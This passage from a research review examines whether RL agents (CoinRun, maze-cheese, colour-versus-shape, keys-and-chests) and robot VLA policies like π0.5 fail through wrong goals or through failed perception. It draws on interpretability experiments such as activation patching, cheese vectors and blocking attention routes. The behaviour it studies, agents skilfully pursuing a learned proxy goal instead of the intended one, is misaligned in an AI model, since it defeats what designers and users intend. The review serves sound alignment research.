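Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, came closer to measuring whether the agent registers displaced coins. They trained a CoinRun agent in the usual way and let it ask an expert for help. The expert was a second agent trained with coins in random places, and it chose the next action whenever the first agent asked. The researchers tested different methods of deciding when to ask, each on 1,000 levels.

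Some methods had the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. It rarely asked when it came to a coin partway through the level, and most often asked at the far wall. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it realized there was no coin to find. The reason may be simpler. In training, the level had always ended at about that point, so the agent had no experience of what to do next.

They then trained a second network on the test levels to decide, at each step, whether the agent or the expert should act. One version received the game image, and the other received only the activity in the agent's penultimate layer, the last stage before its output. The table gives the percentage of the time that each version chose the expert.

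| What the second network saw | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4 | 0 |
| Agent's penultimate layer | 6.1 | 13.4 |

Given the image, the second network requested help only when there was a coin. Given the agent's internal activity instead, it requested help less often when there was a coin than when there wasn't, and tended to do so near ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

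Both versions had the same incentive, so if the coin had been as easy to find in the agent's activity as in the image, the second version would probably have used it. The result is therefore evidence that information about the coin is weak or hard to extract at the penultimate layer.

The stronger conclusion does not follow, because the second network was rewarded when the agent and the expert together reached the coin, not for reporting whether a coin was there. Asking near ledges worked very well, since many coins lay on ledges, and this version still far outperformed the methods that had no training on the test levels. Training therefore did little to encourage the network to detect a faint coin signal. The difference between 6.1% and 13.4% is also inconclusive, because scenes with and without a coin may differ in other ways, such as how close the agent is to a ledge.

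The choice of layer is a bigger limitation. The penultimate layer needs to hold only what the agent uses to choose its actions. An earlier layer could detect the coin clearly, and later layers could discard that information because moving right does not require it. So even if the penultimate layer contained no trace of the coin, the network might still have detected it in an earlier layer.

### The missing measurement

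No published study seems to have traced a CoinRun agent's response to a displaced coin layer by layer. Doing so would require pairs of images that are identical except for the coin, with the coin beside the wall in some pairs and in mid-level in others. Researchers would measure how much the coin changes each layer's activity and the probability of each action. They would have to use the version of the game on which the agent trained, so that missing speed squares could not distort the result.

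The perceptual explanation would gain support if the network's early layers responded strongly to a coin beside the wall but only faintly to one in the middle of the level. The goal explanation would become more likely if the response to the coin in the middle of the level remained strong and distinct from the response to other yellow objects, but the action probabilities hardly changed. Researchers would still have to check that the network represented the coin's location correctly.

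So far, there is strong evidence that the agent's movement follows a rightward proxy, but only weak evidence about whether it perceived the coin. The 2020 network probably wasn't completely blind to coins, since it detected them in ordinary levels. Hilton's guess that the response is fainter and also has less influence fits the available results, but so does a clear response that the later layers discard.

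## Did the maze agents see the objects they passed by?

At least one maze agent kept a detailed internal record of where its goal object was, which makes it a better-supported case of a wrong goal than CoinRun. Another agent often could not have seen the object it seemed to reject, because shrinking its input image had erased the object. Both agents moved skilfully to places their designers had not intended. Researchers found the difference only by looking inside the first agent and checking the second one's input.

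### Cheese or corner

Langosco and colleagues adapted a Procgen game in which a mouse runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and ran to the corner.

They also trained agents with the cheese at a random spot inside a square region in that corner, and varied the region's width from 1 to 16 squares. The wider the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the proxy was no longer perfect in training.

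Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During its training, the cheese had varied within a region of 5 by 5 squares. The agent, a mouse, starts in the bottom left. Its routes to the cheese and to the corner usually overlap at first and then split at a fork, which they call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region.

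The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so it was far from indifferent to cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would therefore be right 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues raised this accuracy to 82.4% using three distances: the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The greater any of these distances, the less likely the agent was to go for the cheese.

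### Channels that follow the cheese

The network has a layer about halfway through with 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, Mini and colleagues saw a patch of activity that moved when they moved the cheese.

To test whether the network used this information about the cheese's location, the researchers replaced the activity of the 11 channels with activity recorded in a different maze and checked whether the most likely action at the fork changed. Across 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The 11% figure should have been close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's location, so they must also carry other information.

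A broader measurement gave a weaker result. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, replacing the channels' activity changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the second maze had its cheese in a random place and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. Replacing the activity of 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. This does not contradict the first test, because an average over all squares can hide a large effect at a few forks, but it suggests that the claim that these channels track the cheese is only approximately true.

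Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse by changing one of the layer's 32,768 numbers. They set that number, a single point in one channel, to a high value, as if cheese were at the matching place in the maze. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

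### Why the corner sometimes won

These results favour the goal explanation for this network. The network detects where the cheese is, this information affects where the mouse goes, and the mouse often reaches cheese in places where there was never any during training. When the mouse goes to the corner instead, the most likely reason is that a tendency to seek the corner has overridden a tendency to seek cheese.

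The single-number edit further supports this reading. The artificial signal had the same strength wherever Mini and colleagues put it, but the mouse was still less likely to follow it to places far from its usual route to the corner. The difference in that experiment therefore cannot come from a fainter signal in the edited channel, as it might with real cheese in an unfamiliar part of the maze. Later layers must give the signal less weight in those places, or fail to turn it into a route.

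Straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the mouse's choice even after the number of steps was taken into account. A mouse that knew where the cheese was and weighed up the effort of getting there should care about the number of steps, not the distance through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that being visually close to the cheese activates the pursuit of it. The mouse's goals could depend on closeness, like those of a person who wants cake only when it is on the table. Its perception could also be limited, if information about the cheese reaches the network's later layers more reliably when the cheese is close to the mouse in the image.

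The evidence for this effect is modest, since leaving out the straight-line distance from fork to cheese lowered the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Leaving out the distance between the cheese and the corner lowered it to 75.9%. This stronger effect is ambiguous too, because cheese near the corner is close both to where the mouse was heading anyway and to where the network learned to recognize cheese.

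### Hiding the cheese from inside the network

Mini and colleagues also deliberately produced something close to a perceptual failure. They recorded the layer's activity in a maze with cheese and again with the cheese removed, and called the difference the cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector from the layer's activity while the mouse was in the maze.

In many mazes, the mouse then behaved just as it did when there was no cheese, moving as competently as before and heading for the corner. The vector from one maze also worked in others, as long as the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Mini and colleagues think the subtraction probably removes the network's ability to see cheese at that location, though in a few mazes it had a different effect from hiding the cheese.

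The unedited network also sometimes went to the corner, even though it registered the cheese. The same network can therefore navigate skillfully to the wrong place whether or not it registers the cheese.

Adding the cheese vector, which should strengthen the cheese signal, did not make the mouse more likely to seek the cheese. This is weak evidence against the explanation that the mouse normally passed cheese by because the signal was too faint. Strengthening a faint signal might have helped, but such doubled activity did not occur in training, so the network may not respond to it sensibly.

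### An agent with only one place to look

Learning what cheese looks like was useful to the network that Mini and colleagues studied, because its cheese could be anywhere in a region of 25 squares during training and going to the corner was not quite enough. In the original demonstration, the cheese was always in the same square during training, so the agent didn't need to learn what it looked like.

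The two kinds of agent behave differently. Mini and colleagues report that the networks trained with cheese in a region of 1 by 1 or 2 by 2 squares never pursued it outside the top right 5 by 5 squares. Those networks may recognize cheese but not tend to seek it, or they may never have learned to recognize it. The 11 channels were found in the other network, so they don't show which explanation is correct.

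In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) looked for responses to cheese in the early layers of a network trained to find cheese near the corner. They found that the first layer responded to walls, paths and corners. In the next block of layers, some channels responded around the mouse, but they found none that responded around the cheese. They suggest that the network may have learned to ignore the cheese because its position in training was so predictable, or that only deeper layers detect it.

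Trim and Grayston's other results suggest that the cheese had some influence. They made saliency maps, similar to the attribution maps for CoinRun. In a maze where the cheese and the corner were equally far away, the area around the cheese had a strong effect, but the mouse set off in the opposite direction. They wondered whether the corner was a stopping point on the way to the cheese. But when they placed the mouse in the corner, it had less than a 10% chance of moving towards the cheese. As with the coin, the maps are evidence that the network was not completely blind to the object, but they do not show that it identified the object.

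### Yellow gem or red line

In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. They concluded that the agent had generalized by colour rather than shape. In an earlier version of the experiment, described by jbkjr and Langosco, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

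*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that objects were sometimes missing from the images the agent received. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a large maze, this leaves each square only two or three pixels wide, and a thin line can disappear if it falls between the pixels that are kept. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was completely invisible in about half and the gem in about a fifth.

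So the agent often couldn't see both objects to choose between them. If the two objects disappear independently, only the gem is visible in 40% of mazes, both objects in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. An agent with no preference that went for whichever object it could see, and otherwise chose at random, would pick the gem 65% of the time. The actual agent picked it 89% of the time, so invisibility probably does not explain the whole preference. But on the same assumptions, even an agent that always chose the gem when it could see it would pick it only about 85% of the time, and in half of the mazes where it saw the gem, it would not have seen the line.

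The shrinking also makes it unclear what information about shape the agent had. A visible object was one to four coloured pixels, and at that size a diagonal line and a gem may differ very little.

### A maze where both objects are visible

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version to remove these problems. Every maze was 5 by 5 squares, so the objects were large enough to remain visible after the shrinking. They redrew the objects in pure colours, because the original yellow line and yellow gem had been slightly different shades. They also removed dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

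They measured skill by how many steps an agent took to reach either object. Trained agents took 4 steps on average, and randomly moving agents took 96. They measured preference by which object the agent reached first, but an agent can also step on an object by accident. To estimate how often this happens, they tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line about 20% of the time. An agent with a complete preference for one object would therefore reach it first in about 80% of trials.

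In the first experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a network's initial weights and its training levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original study, but several had no preference and were just as skilled. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Whether agents preferred colour over shape therefore depended on the colour tested and on the seed.

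### Seeing yellow through one channel

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how computers store colour. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has full red, full green and no blue, so an agent trained to find a yellow line can find it using only the red numbers or only the green ones, and nothing in training favours either.

The table shows what two such agents would register on a black background.

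| Choice at test | Agent using the red channel | Agent using the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Both | Only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Only the gem | Both |
| Red line or green line | Only the red line | Only the green line |

An agent that relies on the green channel goes to the yellow gem rather than the red line because the gem is the only object it detects, so it has not rejected the line. When the choice is between a green line and a yellow gem, it detects both, and the green line looks exactly like the yellow line from its training. If it then picks the line, it seems to have switched from preferring a colour to preferring a shape, though its way of finding objects has not changed.

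To test this idea, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly between them, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. If the idea is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to do so, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

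This is good evidence that many apparent preferences for colour were failures to detect the other object. But the relationship was weaker than Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected, and some results do not fit. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the line. A yellow line looks the same as a red one in that channel, so the agents should have chosen a yellow line over a red gem, but about half went for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this.

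Some of the agents trained on the red line also chose it over a blue or green line more than 80% of the time. They should not have been able to do this without steering around the other line, because they would otherwise have touched it by accident too often. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may have mistaken the other line for a wall, which would mean that they did detect it.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one highly skilled agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent did worse than random movement when both lines appeared in only one channel. The agents' training differed only in the seed, so a finding about one agent's preference may not hold for another trained the same way.

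Colour can mislead an agent about location as well. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes small mazes in which an agent must fetch a key and unlock a door to reach its goal. In training, the colour of the key and door depended on where the door was, but in testing both were always grey. All the agents performed almost perfectly in training, but only one type, "HideColors", did well in testing. An agent that had learned to find the door by its colour could fail the test while still pursuing the same goal.

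### Hundreds of agents with consistent choices

A later experiment by Brown and Young found the opposite preference. They trained 298 agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had a single goal object throughout, while others trained on a second one after the first. Each square of the maze filled 16 by 16 pixels of the agent's image, so objects did not vanish as they had in the original experiment.

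Brown and Young then gave every agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs that they could form from 24 objects, with 100 trials per pair. They wanted to know whether the choices were consistent, so that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They gave each object a score V for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. In this system, the probability of choosing A over B is

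P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

Scores calculated from three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Nothing in training required the agents to be consistent about objects they had never had to choose between.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But this depended on the shape, since an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. In Brown and Young's fitted model, crosses had the greatest influence on what agents later pursued, followed by rings and plus signs. Diamonds had less influence than red or blue.

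This doesn't necessarily contradict the original preference for colour, because the networks and mazes differed and an object of a few pixels has almost no shape to prefer. Each agent was trained with a single seed, so its scores could change on retraining, but the pattern across hundreds of agents is more reliable.

### Wanting an object or detecting it

An agent may consistently choose one object over another because it notices that object more easily, even if it wants both equally. Suppose an agent notices object A 90% of the time and object B 50% of the time, and chooses at random when it notices both. It will reach A first in 67.5% of trials and B first in 27.5%, and will notice neither in 5%. With more objects, its choices would follow a stable ranking from the most noticeable to the least. Elo scores could predict those choices well, even though the agent had no preferences among the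 objects it noticed.

Brown and Young's results hint at this. Of all the colours and shapes used as goals in training, black had the least influence on later choices, and the maze walls were also black. Agents trained to reach black objects relied on shape instead. They may have learned little liking for black, and the simplest explanation is that black is a poor cue for finding an object among black walls.

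Brown and Young's model predicts that training on one object raises the value of others according to how similarly the network represents them. Some agents came to pursue features they had never trained on, which Brown and Young call feature confusion. If an agent trained on diamonds pursues circles, it may value circles too, or it may mistake them for diamonds, and the model does not separate these possibilities.

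Training history provides some evidence that the agents' choices depend on more than how visible the objects are. Agents that trained first on one object and then on another often kept a preference for features of the first. Each object is drawn the same way in every agent's images, so differences in visibility can't explain why agents with different training histories choose differently. But training can also change what a network detects, so the earlier training could still have affected which objects the agents recognize.

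The trials in which an agent reached neither object within 200 steps are ambiguous for the same reason. The agent may have had no interest in the objects, or it may not have detected them. Brown and Young treat "neither" as a third option with its own score, which works well for prediction but doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Keys that are only pictures

In the keys-and-chests game that Langosco and colleagues adapted, an agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

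Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it learned this goal because it could make progress more often by aiming for keys than for chests. Every key was useful in training, so seeking keys worked well. In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi proposed that the goal could instead be to collect all the keys and then open all the chests, which fits much of the same behaviour.

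The agent also occasionally tried to collect the on-screen icons of keys it already held. Langosco and colleagues mention these attempts as part of the evidence that its goal is to collect keys. The attempts could also be a perceptual error, with the agent mistaking the icons for keys it could still pick up.

These readings are compatible, and the second is hard to reject. Even an agent that wants keys for their own sake gains nothing by chasing icons it cannot collect. An agent that wanted only to open chests might also chase them if it thought it needed another key. The icon error is therefore good evidence that the agent misidentified the icons, but weak evidence about which goal it was pursuing. The test levels probably made the mistake more likely, because an agent with spare keys would have had more icons on display than it was used to.

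Collecting surplus keys from the maze is better evidence that the agent wants keys, since those keys are real and the agent reaches them. But a chest-seeking agent might do the same if it did not register how many keys it held or how few chests were left. The agent never had to compare the two numbers in training, where keys were always scarce.

A later study of a related game helps distinguish between some of these possibilities. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that had to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order to open the locks on its way to a gem. When the researcher removed the locks and placed each object in a separate arm of a maze, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key first 93% of the time.

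This agent could evidently tell the objects apart. A simple classifier identified the agent's current target from the activity of one layer with 99.3% accuracy. Adding the same number to all the activity in a later layer made the agent go to the green key first in up to 94% of trials, and a similar change in the first layer sent it to the gem in 50%. Since the network could guide the agent to the other objects, a failure to detect them is unlikely to be why the agent chose the blue key.

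The agent may still have missed that the locks were gone, since none of these measurements shows whether the network registered their absence. In training, the blue key came first because locks blocked the way, so an agent whose goal was the gem would also start with the blue key if it treated the locks as still there.

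## Why do robot arms reach smoothly for the wrong place?

A robot arm trained to pick up an object often reaches smoothly for the object's old place after someone moves it. Some of the policies that control such arms seem unable to match the object's name to the object in its new place. At least one policy can do this for many objects, but it has also learned to link the instruction to the old place, and that link usually overrides the match. The arm's movements look much the same in both cases.

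These policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Because a VLA receives its goal in words, researchers can change the instruction and the object's position independently. The CoinRun agent received no instruction, so researchers could only move the coin.

### From an instruction to a movement

Developers usually build a VLA by further training a vision-language model on demonstrations of a robot doing tasks. The network divides each camera image into small patches and the instruction into words or parts of words. Each piece becomes a token, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. The updates rely on attention, which lets each token take in information from other tokens in proportions that the network calculates for each input. The token for "butter" can take in information from the patches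 that show the butter, and in some models those patches can also take in information from the word.

A second part of the network, the action expert, produces the movement. In a VLA called π0.5, the action expert starts with random numbers that stand for a series of ten small movements and refines them in ten steps. At each step, the network uses the images and the instruction to predict a velocity v, the direction in which the numbers should change. The robot carries out the first five movements, then the process repeats with new images, so the policy can keep correcting the arm's course.

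To reach the right object, a policy has to combine what the instruction asks for with where things are. Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, write this as

G = V(S)

where S is the requested object, V is the layout that gives each object a location, and G is the location to reach. They looked for these three quantities in π0.5 and two other VLAs by activation patching, which means copying internal activity from one run into another and measuring how the planned movement changes.

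In one comparison, the first run had an apple on the left, a banana on the right and a request for the apple. The second run swapped the fruits and requested the banana, so both targets were on the left. Copying the early activity of the token "banana" from the second run into the first made the arm reach right, towards the banana, so that activity encoded which object to pick up but not its location. In another comparison, the instructions were the same and only the layout differed. Copying the later activity of the text tokens changed where the arm reached, so by that stage these tokens encoded a location. In π0.5, image tokens encoded it too.

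The experiment covered 13 pairs of objects in two positions, and only the first moment of each episode. It shows that these networks can compute a location from the request and the scene. A wrong reach could come from an error in S, in V or in combining them, or from something else that influences the arm and competes with the computed location. As in CoinRun and the mazes, we can't tell from skilled movement which of these happened.

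### High scores and grasps at nothing

Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard test repeats the training tasks with only tiny changes in where the objects start, so a policy can score well by repeating its training movements. They built a harder version that changes the objects, their positions, the instructions or the surroundings, and used it to test the VLAs OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5.

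Models that scored above 90% on the standard test nearly always failed when objects moved or the task changed. In one example, the instruction was to pick up the salad dressing and put it in the basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing altogether, the arm still grasped at the spot where the bottle usually stood. When they moved the object, the arm reached for the object's old position.

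The test also measured how far an object could move before the policies failed. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 collapsed once the displacement passed 0.2 units and then dropped to zero, while π0.5 still succeeded some of the time up to roughly 0.4 units. On the Goal part of the test, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time after objects had moved, and OpenVLA and π0 never did.

### Why "memorization" does not identify the cause

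Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized action sequences and layouts. This describes the behaviour well, because the arm repeats at test what it did in training. But it leaves open what triggers the old movement and whether the policy detected the change.

The grasp at nothing doesn't show whether the policy failed to find the salad dressing or ignored it, because there was no dressing elsewhere to find. When the arm picked up the soup, its policy may have mistaken the soup for dressing or made no use of the object's appearance. When the dressing had moved, the policy may have failed to find it, or found it and sent the arm to the old place anyway.

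An arm controlled by π0.5 probably does not replay stored coordinates, which would be the simplest form of memorization. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) shifted an object by 10 cm and found that the arm followed it. In nine further trials, they swapped the requested object with another and also shifted the objects. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift but went for the wrong object, the one now near the requested object's old place. Vision still guided the arm's movement but did not correct its choice of object.

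Chen and colleagues classified 381 trials in which they had altered the scene or the instruction. The arm followed a behaviour from training in 69% of them, did roughly what the new situation required in 27%, and moved without a coherent path in only 4%. Nearly all the failures would therefore look like goal misgeneralization under the competence criterion.

The trigger for the old movement also varies. Zhou and colleagues saw the arm carry out its usual task when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters, which suggests that the scene alone was enough. But Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found that replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success at the original task from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO's Object tasks, and from 98.0% to 11.7% on its Goal tasks. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so the policy needs the instruction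 to know which task to do.

### Following the scene or following the instruction

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLAs on five LIBERO tasks to find out what makes the arm go to the old place. It recorded where the gripper first closed, and counted a "reach" only if that was on the requested object. This measure is more informative than task success, because an arm can find the right object and then drop it.

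The first test swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five of the six models closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes, and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, went to the old position in 121 of 200 episodes and reached the moved object in 42.

This test cannot separate two possible causes, because both lead the arm to the same spot. The arm may go where it always goes in that scene, which Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut. Or it may respond to the words "pick up the butter" by going where the butter stood in training, which they call an instruction shortcut.

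The second test distinguishes them by keeping the scene and changing the request. Suppose one scene in the demonstrations always came with a request for soup, which stood at A. The butter stands at C in this scene, but it stood at B in the demonstrations where it was requested. If someone asks for the butter in this scene, an arm that follows the scene goes to A, one that follows the instruction shortcut goes to B, and one guided by the butter's actual position goes to C. The table shows where the gripper first closed.

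| Model | Episodes | Scene's usual target (A) | Requested object's old place (B) | Requested object (C) | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

Changing the instruction had almost no effect on where OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA sent the arm, and little effect on where SmolVLA sent it. The three π models responded to the change, but mostly by sending the arm to where the requested object used to be. All six models had looked similar when only the object moved.

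### The same mistake with different attention

π0 and π0.5 both usually return to the old place, and both grew out of the same vision-language model, PaliGemma. Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention the tokens of an object's name paid to the image patches showing that object, before and after it moved. In PaliGemma, which has had no robot training, this attention follows the object.

In π0.5, attention from an object's name also follows the object when it moves. When a wine bottle was moved, the share of its name's attention that fell on the new location rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, the patches showing the object received 6.4 times as much attention from its name as the average patch. When the instruction named a different object, the same patches received only 1.3 times the average, so π0.5 was responding to the name and not just to a conspicuous object. In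 π0, the patches showing the object received only 0.8 times the average attention from its name.

The difference existed before either model trained on LIBERO, and both trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations. π0 probably lost much of its ability to find a named object during its earlier robot training, while π0.5 kept it.

Attention is an imperfect measure of perception because it shows where a token gets information, but not whether the network identifies the object or uses that information. A network might also locate an object without the name's tokens attending to it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also changed only the object's name in the instruction and measured how much each image token changed. In π0.5, the tokens showing the two named objects changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as those showing neither. In π0, they changed only about half as much as the rest. These results support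 the same conclusion, but they still don't show what controls the arm's movement.

### Blocking one route at a time

In π0.5, the instruction can affect the movement by two routes. On the image route, information passes from the instruction tokens to the image tokens and then to the action expert. On the direct route, it passes straight from the instruction tokens to the action expert. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route by setting the relevant attention to zero, without changing the images, the instruction or the trained weights.

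The results could distinguish three possibilities. If π0.5 had lost the ability to find moved objects, blocking the direct route should not help it reach them. If it could find them but didn't use what it found, blocking the image route should not make it reach them less often. If it used what it found but something on the direct route overrode it, blocking the image route should make it reach them less often, and blocking the direct route should make it reach them more often.

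In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood where other objects had stood in training, so the arm might have gone there because it had learned to reach for that location. Zhang and colleagues did not count those cases as reaches, which lowers the starting figure from about 42 to 29. The table shows where the gripper first closed in 200 episodes per condition, and how often the arm completed the task.

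| Route blocked | Moved object | Its old place | Elsewhere or not counted | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 52 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 88 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 75 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 110 | 8 |

Blocking the image route eliminated the 29 successful reaches, so they had depended on that route. Blocking the direct route instead more than doubled the successful reaches and nearly halved the returns to the old place. Only 4 successful reaches remained when both routes were blocked, so the extra reaches also came from the image route. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave the same pattern, with 35 successful reaches normally, none with the image route blocked and 71 with the direct route blocked.

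General damage to the policy is an unlikely explanation. With the objects in their familiar places, π0.5 still reached the right one in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route and, in the repeat, in 213 of 250 episodes without the image route. Either route can usually bring the arm to an object in its usual place. The two routes conflict only when the object has moved, so ordinary tests do not expose the problem.

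Zhang and colleagues also tested what the direct route contributes, using a task with orange juice. They sent the correct instruction along the image route and an instruction naming a second object along the direct route. The gripper first closed at the second object's old place in 16 of 50 episodes, but never did so when both routes carried the correct instruction. The direct route can therefore pull the arm towards a place that the policy associates with the wording.

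So π0.5 located the moved object at least some of the time, and this information affected the arm, but a stronger influence usually overrode it. This resembles the maze network, which tracked cheese it often did not pursue. The stronger influence might work like an outdated belief about where the butter is, or like a tendency to go to a certain place regardless of what is there. Blocking the direct route would remove either one.

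The two routes also overlap more than their names suggest. In π0.5, the instruction tokens already contain information from the images, and Swann and colleagues found that later text tokens can carry a target's location. Blocking the direct route therefore removes some information about the scene along with the habit.

The same experiment is less conclusive for π0, which never reached the moved object in the 200 episodes, whether Zhang and colleagues blocked the image route, the direct route or neither. This fits a policy that cannot find the object. But blocking the image route cut π0's returns to the old place from 197 to 126, so part of its habit of going there seems to depend on that route. That part of the habit would remain when the direct route is blocked, and might hide a weak ability to find the object.

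### Correcting the arm without retraining it

If π0.5 already uses the moved object's location, strengthening that influence should help. Zhang and colleagues did this by calculating the velocity v three times at each step: once normally, once with the main camera's image tokens blocked from the object names, and once with the action expert blocked from the instruction. The difference between the normal velocity and the second one gives the contribution of the image route, v_g. The difference between the normal velocity and the third gives the contribution of the direct route, v_d. The corrected velocity is

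v′ = v + 5v_g − v_d

which amplifies the first contribution and subtracts the second. The method requires no further training, and nobody tells the policy where the object is.

Across the ten Object tasks with moved objects, the correction raised the share of episodes in which the arm reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. The corrected policy reached the target in every episode where the original did, and in 153 more of the 500 episodes. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, success fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

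Zhang and colleagues chose the weights 5 and 1 partly using tasks and starting positions that were also in the test. On the episodes that shared neither, the reaching rate still rose from 18.2% to 42.5%, so the choice of weights does not explain the gain.

Because π0.5's trained weights stayed the same, the correction must have drawn on information the policy already had, not taught it to recognize something new. An improvement after retraining would be weaker evidence, because retraining can also improve perception.

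Results for individual objects show that one policy can fail for different reasons. The original π0.5 never reached the moved milk in 50 episodes, while the corrected version reached it in 46. The original also never reached the moved barbecue sauce, but the correction made no difference. The words "BBQ sauce" drew no more attention to the sauce than other objects' names did, so π0.5 probably could not match that name to the bottle. The milk and sauce failures would have looked the same to someone watching the uncorrected arm.

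Strengthening the effect of the whole instruction works less well. An existing method that does this raised reaching only to 26.6%, because it amplifies both routes at once. With the alphabet soup, it reduced reaches from 21 of 50 to 5, and most of the first grasps landed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been.

How far the target has moved also affects success. In a separate set of scenes, the uncorrected π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 cm, but only 24% of those that had moved more than 30 cm. The correction raised success on the farther targets to 50%. Even π0 reached 42.5% of the targets that had moved less than 20 cm, although its attention does not reliably follow them.

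The wrong reaches may look smooth because the instruction chooses the general destination and vision then guides the hand to whatever is there. The action expert attends more to an object when the gripper is close to it, especially through the wrist camera. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this nearby view helps the arm adjust its grasp but does not redirect it across the table. Chen and colleagues' observations fit this account, since their arm followed small shifts but kept to the wrong object.

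### A request that registers without steering the arm

Other studies had already found that a VLA can register which object someone wants and still send the arm to another one. Jiang and colleagues kept the scene the same and asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two policies that also learn to predict future images. In simulation, 86.5% to 98.3% of attempts went to the original object, depending on the model, and at most 13.0% to the requested one.

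Jiang and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of the two VLAs. The classifiers identified the requested object almost perfectly, even though the request seldom determined what the arm picked up. Because they read the tokens of the instruction, which contain the object's name, their success shows that the request was still present inside the network, but not that the network had found the object in the image.

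In one π0.5 example, Jiang and colleagues changed the request from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but attention from the new name stayed on the tomato sauce. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that π0.5's attention usually follows the named object, because barbecue sauce was the exception to that finding too.

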